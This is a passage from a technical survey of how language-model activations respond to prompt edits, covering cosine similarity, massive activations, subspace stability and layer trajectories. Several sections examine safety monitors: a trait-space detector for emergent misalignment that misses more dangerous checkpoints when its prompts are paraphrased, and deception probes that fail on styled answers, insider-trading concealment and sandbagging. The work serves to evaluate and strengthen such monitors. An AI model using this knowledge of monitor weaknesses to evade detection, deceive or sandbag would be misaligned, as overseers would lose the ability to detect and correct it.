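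Measurements on real models show a similar crowding. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, averaged the cosine between randomly chosen words from different sentences. The average would be 0 if activations pointed equally in all directions, but in GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. This tendency, called anisotropy, can reverse the meaning of a result. Suppose a word's activations in two different sentences have a cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0, the sentence has hardly affected the word, but if they average 0.99, the word's two activations are less similar than those of random words are on average. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the random-word average for the same layer, which gives 0.95 in the first case and −0.04 in the second.

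Much of this anisotropy comes from very few coordinates, as Timkey and van Schijndel found in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021). They split the cosine into one term per coordinate:

contribution of coordinate i = aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity between two activations is the sum of the contributions from each coordinate. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 coordinates supplied 97% of the average cosine between random tokens. In two late layers of XLNet, another early language model, a single coordinate supplied more than 99%.

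A large coordinate does little harm if it has the same value in every activation, because it pushes all the cosines towards 1 but leaves their order mostly intact. A large coordinate that varies is worse, because it can determine which pairs look similar. To tell these cases apart, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinates and checked how well the new similarities predicted the old ones. When they removed three coordinates from GPT-2's last layer, the new similarities explained only 23% of the variance in the old ones. When they removed one coordinate from BERT's second-to-last layer, the figure was 5%.

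These coordinates respond strongly to full stops and to the first token of the input. In most layers of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two first tokens was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens in other positions. Timkey and van Schijndel observed this in Wikipedia text and did not edit any prompts. But if one prompt ends in a full stop and another ends in a word, comparing their last-token activations would compare a token that these coordinates respond to strongly with one that they don't.

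### Massive activations

Later models contain more extreme values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a "massive activation" as a single coordinate whose value is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA 2 7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The massive values always appear in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

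Massive activations make the cosine sensitive to punctuation. If a prompt to LLaMA 2 7B is one sentence with a full stop at the end, the last token is the first full stop and has massive activations. The cosine between the last-token activations of two such prompts would be close to 1 regardless of their content. Without the full stop, the last token is an ordinary word. If another sentence comes first, the final full stop is an ordinary token too, because the earlier full stop has the massive activations instead. In LLaMA 2 13B and GPT-2, only the first token has massive activations, while in Mixtral 8x7B, commas and words such as "and" and "of" can have them as well.

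Tokeniser settings can also change where massive activations occur. Many tokenisers can add a special beginning-of-sequence token before the text. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral 7B has its massive activations at the first full stop when this token is absent. When the token is present, they occur at that token instead.

Sun and colleagues also set the massive activations to zero in an early layer of LLaMA 2 7B, which cut its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy at 68.94%. The model depends on these activations, but they are nearly constant and carry almost no information about the particular input. An analyst can therefore leave them out of a comparison between prompts, as long as they stay in place when the model runs.

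Massive activations remain common in newer models. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces them to one coordinate in the input to a single MLP. When that coordinate is extreme enough, the MLP writes the massive values into the residual stream. A prompt edit that moved the coordinate far enough could therefore change the cosine sharply, even if the rest of the activation hardly moved.

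In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how much of the variation between tokens massive activations account for. In the middle layers of ten models, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component. Leaving out the first token of each text cut the figure from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen 2.5 7B it was still 99.7%. Massive activations should therefore have little effect on last-token readings in Llama 3.1 8B and are unlikely to explain the question-mark curves, but the same cannot be assumed for Qwen.

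### Baselines for different models

Raw cosines aren't directly comparable across models, since a cosine of 0.8 between two prompts is ordinary in Pythia 6.9B but would be unusually high in Llama 3.1 8B. Schulte and Rügamer compared the last-token activations of different texts, using 10,000 Wikipedia texts. The average cosine was about 0.8 in Pythia and about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral 7B, with little change from layer to layer.

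The prompts affect the baseline too. Schulte and Rügamer found averages that stayed near 0.2 in a Llama model, while Liu and colleagues found averages that moved from 1.0 or 0.0 to 0.6 in the chat version of the same model. Chat training may account for part of the gap, but short questions also have more in common with each other than encyclopedia passages do. The baseline should therefore use the same model, layer, readout position and type of prompt as the comparison.

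### Repairing cosine similarity

Each of the usual repairs can remove something the researcher wanted to measure:

| Repair | What it corrects | What it can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average (centring) | A part that all the prompts share | Any meaning they all share |
| Also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation (standardising) | A few coordinates with large or highly variable values | The difference between strong signals and faint noise |
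| Remove the top principal components | Dominant directions, even if spread over many coordinates | Meaning, if it causes most of the variation |
| Give all prompts the same last token | Differences in which token comes last | Most of the effect of the user's own last token |
| Report angles | Values crowded near 1 | Nothing, but the order of the pairs stays the same |

Timkey and van Schijndel compared several of these repairs in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They checked how closely the cosines followed human similarity ratings of word pairs in four datasets.

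Standardising worked best, improving on the raw cosine everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centring alone helped in most layers but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates varied too much for a constant correction. Removing the top seven principal components usually helped, but it failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Removing only the first component worked better in RoBERTa, but removing any number of components made no significant difference in GPT-2.

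They also tried replacing each coordinate's value with its rank within the activation. This improved the match with human ratings in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardising did. Ranking needs no reference prompts, but it discards the sizes of the values, and the dominant coordinates still rank at the top or bottom.

The reference prompts determine what centring removes. If a researcher centres a set of only harmful requests, the average includes whatever represents harm, and subtracting it makes those requests look unrelated. Centring harmful and harmless prompts separately erases the difference between the groups. For a study of harm, the average should come from a mix of both groups, with the same proportion of prompts ending in a question mark in each. To remove the effect of the question mark, the researcher can then subtract separate averages for prompts that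 do and don't end in "?", each taken over the same mixture of topics.

Standardising divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so a coordinate that varied by 20 because of the topic and one that varied by 0.05 because of noise then count equally. The division is impossible when a coordinate doesn't vary. For example, at the start of the model, every prompt that ends in "?" has the same last-token activation, so all the standard deviations are zero.

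Removing principal components is riskiest when the researcher is studying the largest difference in the data. Suppose half the prompts are harmful, and the harmful and harmless prompts lie 3 units on opposite sides of the mean along some axis, giving a variance of 9. If no other direction has a variance above 4, that axis is the first principal component, and removing it erases the difference between the two groups. It helps to look at the prompts with the highest and lowest values on a component before removing it.

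A few very long activations can also distort the averages and components. Delisle and Tan ran into this problem when they measured how accurately some published SAEs for Qwen models reconstruct activations. The error outside the first component was roughly 100 to 200 times the error across all directions together. The two errors were nearly equal after they removed activations more than five times as long as the median, which were only about 0.8% of the total. The same filter could protect an average used for centring. But if the activation at the prompt's last token is itself that long, the researcher needs another readout position.

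A shared last token is easy to arrange because the chat template already supplies one. In the algebra above, two versions of the same question would then have a raw cosine of 1, and two different questions would have 0.7. This ranks the pairs correctly, but the range is narrow, so centring is still useful. The template also doesn't cancel an edit completely. David and colleagues found that changing the user's final punctuation still changes the activation's direction at the marker that follows.

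Converting cosines to angles makes the narrow range easier to read. In the example with one dominant coordinate, a cosine of 0.990 is an angle of 8.1°, and 0.980 is 11.4°. But the angle between the full vectors doesn't show that the two remainders in the first case are 90° apart.

### The case for keeping it

Raw cosine similarity is a poor measure of whether two prompts mean the same thing, but the activations may still contain that information. Earlier work had found that similarities in the last layers of these models hardly matched human ratings, and some researchers concluded that the late layers no longer represent word meaning well. Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few coordinates had hidden the information. After they standardised the activations, the late layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones, or better.

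Cosine similarity also needs no labels and works on a single pair of prompts, so a researcher can compare each prompt directly with its edited version. Computing the averages and standard deviations for the repair takes one pass over some reference prompts, and the list of contributions shows which coordinates produced the result. FlowLens requires fitting a basis and choosing the number of components. It also starts by subtracting an average, but Liu and colleagues compared it with uncentred cosine similarity, so some of its apparent advantage may come from centring.

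Timkey and van Schijndel did not test whether standardising activations keeps the cosine similarity between whole prompts stable when someone deletes a question mark. They studied single words and averaged each over 200 to 500 sentences, which would smooth out most effects of punctuation. Their models are also much older and smaller than current chat models.

The 450 XSTest questions would allow such a test. For each question without its question mark, the researcher would find the most similar of the 450 versions with the mark, and count how often it is the same question. Guessing would succeed once in 450 tries. A method that tracks only depth or final punctuation would do little better than guessing, and one that reacts strongly to the missing question mark would also score poorly. The researcher could test raw cosine, standardised cosine and FlowLens's three coordinates on the same activations,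 layer by layer.

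## Subspace methods

Cosine similarity uses every coordinate of an activation, whereas a subspace method uses only the components along a few directions, usually chosen from the activations of many prompts. Editing a prompt can move its activation within a fixed subspace. If the researcher refits the subspace on edited prompts, the subspace itself can also rotate.

### Fitting a subspace and projecting onto it

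The usual way to choose the directions is principal component analysis. Take n activations x₁ to xₙ with average μ. Their covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together:

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions v that C stretches without turning, so that Cv = λv. The factor λ is the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the activations along v. The researcher keeps the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, gives each a length of 1, and places them side by side as the columns of a matrix V. A prompt with activation x then has k coordinates z in the subspace and a remainder r outside it:

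z = Vᵀ(x − μ)

r = (x − μ) − Vz

If x − μ is (3, 4, 12) and the subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates, z is (3, 4) and r is (0, 0, 12). The method keeps only z, which has length 5, while x − μ has length 13. The subspace can miss this much for a single prompt even when it captures 95% of the variance over the whole set, so it is worth checking the length of r for each prompt.

Projection never moves two activations further apart, and it usually brings them much closer together. Projecting onto a random three-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space shrinks a typical difference to about 2.7% of its length. A researcher who only measures how far activations move when the prompt is edited will therefore find almost any subspace more stable than the raw activations. Distances between prompts with different meanings shrink too, so the comparison needs the ratio of same-meaning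 to different-meaning distances.

### Principal angles

Suppose a researcher fits one plane to clean prompts and another to edited ones. Comparing the two first components can be misleading, because many different pairs of perpendicular directions span the same plane. Principal angles avoid this problem. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, define them using the matrix VᵀW, where V and W hold the directions of the two subspaces. Its singular values σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σₖ give the angles:

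θᵢ = arccos σᵢ

The first singular value is the highest cosine between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the highest cosine between directions at right angles to that first pair, and so on.

For example, let the first plane have the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the second (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.87, 0.5). The singular values are 1 and 0.87, so the principal angles are 0° and 30°. The planes share one line and meet there at 30°. If the second plane's directions are instead (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0), each direction is 53° from its counterpart in the first plane, but both singular values are 1 and both principal angles are 0° because the planes are identical.

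In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They found that many single features did not recur from one autoencoder to the next, but the subspaces those features span did. This is stability under retraining rather than under edits to the prompt.

### The argument for FlowLens

Liu and colleagues fitted FlowLens to both versions of the prompts together in their question-mark experiment, but they also offer a theoretical argument about fitting each version separately. If the covariance matrices for prompts with and without question marks differ only slightly, they argue, perturbation theory implies that the leading eigenvectors stay close and that each prompt's projection onto the first component hardly changes. They cite Weyl's theorem in support.

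Weyl's theorem is about eigenvalues:

|λⱼ − λ′ⱼ| ≤ ‖C − C′‖

The norm on the right is the most that the difference matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. The theorem limits how much the variance along each component can change, but not how much the component's direction can change. *Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2017) notes in an appendix that matrices that are close have close eigenvalues, but that close eigenvectors also require a gap between the eigenvalues.

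The Davis–Kahan theorem covers the eigenvectors. In the version by Yu and colleagues, the angle θ between the old and new j-th component satisfies:

sin θ ≤ 2‖C − C′‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁)

For the first component, the only gap that matters is the one between the first and second eigenvalues. This version of the theorem uses only the eigenvalues of C, whereas the original mixes those of both matrices, so a researcher can check the gap before editing any prompts. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) likens the gap to signal strength and the change in the matrix to noise.

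A case with two coordinates shows how much the gap matters. Suppose the coordinates have variances of 1.1 and 1.0 and are uncorrelated, so C is diag(1.1, 1.0), with those numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An edit to the prompts adds a covariance of 0.1 between the coordinates. The new eigenvalues are 1.05 ± √(0.05² + 0.1²), or 1.162 and 0.938. The new top direction follows from tan 2θ = 2 × 0.1 / (1.1 − 1.0) = 2, which gives an angle of 32°. The table compares this with the same edit to diag(11, 1):

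| Original matrix | Gap | Eigenvalues move by | Top direction turns by | Davis–Kahan limit on sin θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1.1, 1.0) | 0.1 | 0.062 | 32° | 2 |
| diag(11, 1) | 10 | 0.001 | 0.6° | 0.02 |

The change has a norm of 0.1 in both rows, and the results in both are consistent with Weyl's theorem. The Davis–Kahan bound in the first row is useless because it is at least 1, and no sine exceeds 1.

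How far the top direction turns also depends on the form of the change. Adding 0.1 to the first variance of diag(1.1, 1.0) doesn't turn it. Moving 0.06 of variance from the first coordinate to the second gives diag(1.04, 1.06) and turns it by 90°, although this change is smaller than the one in the table. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) derives a tighter limit for changes that are uncorrelated with the original matrix. This limit may not apply to deleting every question mark, because that change is systematic.

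A subspace can stay fixed while the components that span it rotate. If we add a third coordinate with a variance of 0.1 and the edit leaves it unchanged, the top direction still turns by 32°, but the plane of the first two components doesn't move. The plane's stability depends on the gap between the second and third eigenvalues, which is 0.9. By the general form of the theorem from Yu and colleagues, no change with a norm of 0.1 could tilt this plane by more than about 18°.

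The stability of FlowLens's three-dimensional subspace therefore depends on the gap between the third and fourth eigenvalues. But Liu and colleagues compare their fine-tuned models by the third component alone, which is stable only if its eigenvalue is well separated from both the second and the fourth. Its cosine similarity falls to 0.75, an angle of 41°. The paper doesn't list the neighbouring eigenvalues, so a reader can't tell whether training moved the subspace or only mixed the second and third components within it. Liu and colleagues criticise layer-by-layer principal component analysis because its axes rotate between models, but pooling the layers doesn't remove that risk if two eigenvalues are close.

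The argument also assumes that the covariance hardly changes, but this was not measured. The assumption is false at the start of the model, where the last-token activations have no variance when the prompts end in a question mark but some variance when it is removed. This change may still be small compared with the variance in later layers.

### Stable covariance, moving prompts

Individual prompts can move a long way even if the covariance and its components hardly change. If 450 prompts have a variance of 1 along the first component and an edit moves one of them from 0 to 3, the variance rises by only 2%. If two prompts at 5 and −5 trade places, the covariance doesn't change at all, though each prompt has moved by 10. A monitor that classifies prompts one at a time would get both wrong.

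A shift shared by all the prompts also leaves the covariance unchanged, because the calculation subtracts the average. If deleting the question mark added the same vector to every activation, C and C′ would be identical, but every uncentred projection could change.

Liu and colleagues expect a prompt's projection to change by much less than 1, a limit that is harder to meet when activation vectors are long. The last-layer activations they measured have an average length of about 942, so a rotation of only 0.6° in the first component can change the projection by more than 9. The limit should instead be a fraction of the distance between unrelated prompts.

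### Paraphrasing the prompts that define the directions

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested paraphrases directly, but they reworded the prompts used to build their monitor rather than the prompts it is applied to. Further training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, can make a model behave badly on unrelated prompts (emergent misalignment). The monitor checks for this during training, using saved versions of the model (checkpoints).

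They used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. The trait's direction is the difference between the two groups' average final-token activations, scaled to length 1.

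Each checkpoint was run on 115 neutral prompts, and its activations were averaged to measure how far the average had moved along each of the seven directions since training began. In a principal component analysis of these measurements from 48 training runs, the first component explained 78.6% of the variance. A separate classifier for each model used the seven measurements to predict how often the model would give misaligned answers, and flagged the checkpoint if the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

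To test the wording, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase all 70 system prompts and built the directions again. They also tried 20 random selections of three prompts out of each five. The table gives the results on 468 checkpoints from training datasets that the classifiers had not seen:

| | Original prompts | Three of each five | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait directions, mean cosine with original | 1 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
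| Trait directions, lowest cosine | 1 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Shared first component, cosine with original | 1 | 0.97 | 0.958 |
| AUC | 0.989 | | 0.984 |
| Dangerous checkpoints missed | 1.8% | 2.8% | 8.8% |
| Safe checkpoints flagged | 2.0% | 5.6% | 2.0% |

Paraphrasing the system prompts barely changed the ranking of checkpoints, but at the fixed threshold the monitor missed 19 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints instead of 4. Lowering the threshold to 5.1% reduced the miss rate to 4.6%. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that anyone who rewords the system prompts should recalibrate the monitor.

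The cosines of 0.88 and 0.958 measure different things, so they don't show that a shared component is more stable than a single direction. A trait direction has 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates, depending on the model, while the shared component has seven, one for each trait. Two random vectors with seven coordinates typically have a cosine of about 0.4 in absolute value, compared with less than 0.02 for vectors with thousands. The seven coordinates are also weights on whichever trait directions the researcher has just built. If paraphrasing turned the harmlessness direction by 30° but left its weight the same, the shared component would appear unchanged.

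The shared component explains 78.6% of the variance, so the second component can explain at most 21.4%. This leaves the eigenvalue gap that the Davis–Kahan theorem requires, so the shared component's stability under rewording is unsurprising. A component whose eigenvalue is close to another's may not be as stable.

Some of the extra misses may come from a change in the prompts' quality rather than their wording. Nghiem and colleagues refined the original system prompts by hand. They then told GPT-4.1 to paraphrase them while preserving the behaviour, its direction and its intensity, but no one refined the paraphrases.

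### One direction against several

In theory, several directions could be more robust than one, because an edit that disturbs one of them may spare the others. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, compares the two on four Gemma 3 models. The data are factual questions with a system prompt that asks for either honest or deliberately false answers, and the probes read the last token of the model's response. Kumar trained probes on the first k principal components and measured their AUC:

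| Components | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

Kumar takes the first row as evidence that deception is not a single direction, but that row tests the direction with the most variance rather than the best single direction. A linear probe on the full activation also uses only one direction, and it reaches at least 0.998 on the same data in every model. The table shows that the direction separating honest from false answers lies mostly within the first ten components and is not the first one.

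Changing the type of deception gives stronger evidence for several directions. When Kumar tested the same probes on answers that contradict the model's own beliefs, their AUCs ranged from 0.147 to 0.753. An AUC far below 0.5 means the probe ranks most pairs in the wrong order.

Kumar also had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate, poet and robot. The full linear probe's average AUC across the styles fell to 0.759 on the 4B model and 0.485 on the 27B model. This test did not vary the number of components, so it doesn't show whether using several would have worked better. After training on four of the styles, the 27B probe scored 0.983 on the other four. Kumar attributes the improvement to more varied training data, but this probe also used layer 34 instead of layer 27. A probe trained only on unstyled answers averaged about 0.92 at layer 34, so the choice of layer made more difference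 than the training data.

Nghiem and colleagues compare several sets of directions using the original system prompts. The figures below are for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, except in the third row, where a linear model did best:

| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| Size of the shared first component only | 18.9% |
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% |
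| First seven principal components of the activation changes | 18.0% |
| Seven unrelated traits, such as humour and formality | 36.9% |
| Seven random directions | 43.9% |

Seven well-chosen directions did much better than one, but seven high-variance components did barely better than the single number. Nghiem and colleagues ran the paraphrase test only on the seven trait directions, so neither study compares one direction with several on the same paraphrased prompts.

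### What high variance leaves out

Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which activations vary most, and differences in meaning may account for little of that variance. Suppose final punctuation contributes a variance of 36, prompt length 25, topic 16 and harmfulness 1, each along its own direction. The first three components would capture 98.7% of the variance but no information about harmfulness, and the first coordinate would mostly reflect how the prompt ends. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the leading components may miss important structure in directions with less variance.

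Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, measured this effect on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used the average activation over the model's response to train deception probes on role-play scenarios and test them on other kinds of deception. In one test, the model plays a trader who may hide insider trading in a report. In another, it deliberately underperforms on a task (sandbagging).

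Probes on the full activation reached an AUC of 0.706 on the trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars searched the first 100 components for the ones that helped most, adding one at a time. Probes on the selected components, about 15 for each test, reached 0.929 and 0.832, although their weights were still fitted only to the role-play data. Probes on the same number of top-variance components scored far lower on both tests. The search selected none of the first five components, so a method that keeps only the first three would have discarded all the selected ones.

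The search used labelled examples from the test datasets, so it shows what is possible rather than what a developer could achieve in advance. Yoo and Skapars also tried selecting components without these labels. They had a language model read the examples at the two ends of each component and rate how useful the contrast would be elsewhere, with instructions to give lower ratings to contrasts based on surface cues or local wording. The 19 components with the top rating gave an AUC of 0.881 on the trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging. The study covers one model and one training dataset. It changes the subject of the text rather than the wording of a prompt, so it doesn't test whether the same components would withstand typos and paraphrases.

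### Choices to report

A stability result for a subspace depends on choices that a reader can't recover from the final number:

| Choice | What to report | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Number of components | The eigenvalues on either side of the cutoff | Repeat with fewer and with more components, measuring stability and discrimination each time |
| Data used for fitting | The prompts, their final punctuation, the layers and readout position, and any centring or scaling | Fit again on different prompts of the same kind and measure the principal angles |
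| Shared or separate fit | Which versions of the prompts went into each fit | Do both |

Some researchers choose the number of components with a permutation test, which compares the eigenvalues with those of shuffled data. The shuffling has to destroy the structure being tested. Kumar applied principal component analysis to differences between activations, compared the eigenvalues with those obtained after random sign flips, and found no significant component in any model. But reversing a whole vector d leaves its contribution to the covariance, ddᵀ, unchanged and alters only the average that the analysis subtracts. If Kumar flipped whole vectors, the real eigenvalues could hardly have exceeded those from the flipped data, however strong the structure. The reported ratios fit this explanation, since the first eigenvalue was between 0.798 and 1.000 times the value it had to exceed.

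A shared fit shows whether edited prompts keep their positions along fixed directions, which is what matters for a monitor that won't be updated once built. Separate fits show whether a second researcher, working with differently punctuated prompts, would find the same directions. Separate fits also require matching the signs before comparing coordinates, because v and −v are equally valid components and software may return either.

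Subspaces fitted to different sets of prompts differ somewhat even without any edits, because each fit uses a limited number of prompts. To measure this difference, the researcher can split the 450 questions at random into halves A and B, then fit one subspace to A with question marks, one to B with question marks and one to B without. Suppose the largest principal angle between the first two subspaces is 12°. If the largest angle between the first and third is 14°, deleting the question marks had little effect. If it is 40°, the deletion rotated the subspace. Repeating the random split shows how much these angles vary by chance.

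## Trajectory methods across layers

Trajectory methods are used in the hope that rewording a prompt shifts its whole path through the layers without changing the path's shape. FlowLens, which pools all the layers, also plots paths, but it returns positions, while the methods below use the differences between layers.

### Displacement, path length and turning angle

The displacement at layer l is the activation after the layer minus the activation before it:

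dₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ

This is exactly what the layer adds to the residual stream. Two summaries of the path follow from it:

path length = Σ ‖dₗ‖

turning angle = arccos( (dₗ · dₗ₊₁) / (‖dₗ‖ ‖dₗ₊₁‖) )

Suppose an activation moves from (0, 0) to (3, 4) and then to (3, 10). The displacements are (3, 4) and (0, 6), with lengths 5 and 6, so the path length is 11. The cosine between them is 24/30 = 0.8, so the path turns by 36.9°, or 0.64 radians.

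Papers use "curvature" for different quantities. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) uses it for the turning angle. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Menger curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three consecutive points. In the example it is 0.115. Doubling all the coordinates halves the Menger curvature but leaves the turning angle at 36.9°, so an edit to the prompt can change one measure and not the other.

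### The cancellation argument

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, explain why paths might be less sensitive to wording. Activations contain large components that persist from layer to layer, including information about the particular token and prompt. Subtracting one layer from the next should remove most of this background. If an edit adds the same vector e at every layer, it cancels completely:

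(hₗ₊₁ + e) − (hₗ + e) = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ

Adding (2, 0) to all three points of the example gives (2, 0), (5, 4) and (5, 10). The displacements are still (3, 4) and (0, 6).

However, each layer computes its output from the edited activation, so the output usually changes too. If eₗ is the effect of the edit at layer l, the displacement changes by eₗ₊₁ − eₗ. Suppose the second layer turns the effect from (2, 0) into (−2, 0). The edited path is then (2, 0), (5, 4) and (1, 10). It stays within 2 of the original path, but its second displacement is (−4, 6) instead of (0, 6), a change of 4. The path length rises from 11 to 12.2 and the turning angle from 37° to 71°. At the last layer, the original and edited activations are only 11° apart, so comparing them directly would show a much smaller change.

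The cancellation also fails when the model repairs an edit, as Kaplan and colleagues found it does with words split into pieces. After a perfect repair, an activation would show no trace of the split, but the displacements across the repairing layers would, because those layers had to add something extra. Over the whole path, the changes in displacement sum to the edit's effect at the end minus its effect at the start. Displacements are therefore most stable when the model passes an edit's effect through its layers without repairing or using it.

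Some evidence suggests that differences in wording matter less in later layers. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) fits a transformation from the activations under one prompt to those under a paraphrase of a second prompt, then tests it on the second prompt's original wording. It works nearly as well as a transformation fitted to the original wording, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA, a model that also takes images, it works this well mainly in the deeper layers.

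When a paraphrase turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the difference between the two prompts can grow across layers. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) applies the model's output step to each layer's activation to see which answer it favours. In the few selected examples shown, the original and the paraphrase differ little in the early and middle layers and more in the later ones. However, the output step may miss early differences that do not yet affect which words the model favours.

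A single layer can also respond differently to two wordings whose activations look alike when they enter it. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B received a counting task in five wordings and answered 14, 8 or the correct 10, depending on the wording. For two of the wordings, the activation entering layer 26 pointed to 10. The contribution of that layer's MLP was 1.75 for the wording the model answered with 14, and 1.06 for the one it answered with 10.

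### Curvature in three small models

Pandey and colleagues measured paths in GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama 1.1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, which have 12, 22 and 28 layers. They used 150 prompts, 30 in each of five families, and averaged the activations over all of a prompt's tokens. The table gives the mean turning angle in radians:

| Family | Example | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic categories | "eagle" | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
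| Lexical variations | "a cat" | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Analogies | "hot is to cold as fast is to" | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Multi-step reasoning | "All mammals breathe air. Dolphins are mammals. Therefore dolphins" | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Ambiguous words | "The bat flew at night" | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Paths for lexical variations turn by 15° to 18° on average, and paths for reasoning prompts turn by 41° to 48°. Among the unambiguous families, reasoning prompts also have the longest paths and lexical variations have the shortest. Pandey and colleagues suggest that curvature increases with the amount of computation a task requires.

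A low average curvature for the lexical family shows that the paths are fairly straight, not that curvature is stable under rewording. If "cat" had a curvature of 0.25 and "a cat" had one of 0.37, their average would still be 0.31. Two paths can also turn by the same angles but go in completely different directions.

Judging roughly by the standard deviations, curvature varies at least as much, relative to its mean, among short phrases such as "cat" and "a cat" as among different reasoning problems. In GPT-2, the standard deviation is 0.05 for lexical variations (16% of the mean) and 0.11 for reasoning prompts (14%). In the other two models, it is 19% and 21% of the mean for lexical variations and 14% for reasoning prompts. Some of the variation among short phrases may come from phrases about different things, or from variations such as "a large gray cat" that add meaning. Subtracting the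 curvature of "cat" from that of "a cat", and likewise for each other pair, would isolate the effect of wording.

The paper does define a measure of stability for such pairs:

stability at layer l = cos(hₗ(p), hₗ(p′))

Here p is a prompt such as "cat", p′ is "a cat", and the activations are averaged over the tokens. This is raw cosine similarity at one layer, so it does not use the path across layers. Pandey and colleagues expected it to rise with depth, but they report no values for it at any layer. A rise would also be hard to interpret without a baseline such as Ethayarajh's average similarity between random words.

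### Prompt length as a rival explanation

The lexical examples have one to four words, while the two reasoning examples have 9 and 16. Attention has more tokens to combine in a longer prompt, so the prompt's path might turn more regardless of the task. Pandey and colleagues did not compare reasoning prompts with other prompts of the same length.

They ran the prompts through untrained versions of the models, where the differences in curvature between families fell below 0.05 radians. Averaging over more tokens therefore does not produce the gap by itself, but a trained model may still respond to length.

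The single words are evidence against a simple length effect. Their curvature is about 0.5, well above that of the lexical variations, most of which are longer. But the comparison is questionable, because "cat" appears as an example in both families. Suppose one lexical prompt in five is a bare word, as in the published examples, and bare words have their usual curvature of 0.51 in GPT-2. With a mean of 0.31, the lexical family would then have a standard deviation of at least 0.10, twice the reported 0.05. Either the bare words in the lexical family have unusually straight trajectories, or something else differed between the families. The caption of another figure, on ambiguous words, attributes one ratio to "mock data", which is another reason to wait for a replication.

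Prompt length could also affect the paper's convergence index, which subtracts the average distance within a category, such as animals, from the average distance to prompts outside it. The index peaks at 0.41 to 0.58 in the later layers, but at only 0.02 to 0.03 with random labels. However, the category members are mostly single words, while the prompts outside include whole sentences, so part of the index may come from this difference in length.

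A fair test would compare the nine-word reasoning prompt about dolphins with a nine-word description, such as "The large gray cat sat near the old wall".

### Keeping the logic and changing the topic

Zhou and colleagues studied paths that run over the steps of an argument rather than the model's layers. Each point is the average final-layer activation over the tokens of one step, with all the earlier steps as context. They had GPT-5 write 30 abstract arguments of 8 to 16 steps, then restate them in 20 topics and four languages, for a total of 2,430 texts. The weather version of one argument begins "If moisture converges over the city, then thunderclouds develop", and the finance version makes the same inferences about a company's ability to pay interest.

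They then compared texts that shared the same logic, topic or language. The table gives the results for Qwen3 0.6B. The values for position and velocity (the displacement between steps) are average cosine similarities, and those for curvature are correlations between two texts' sequences of Menger curvatures.

| Measure | Same logic | Same topic | Same language | Same logic, steps shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
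| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

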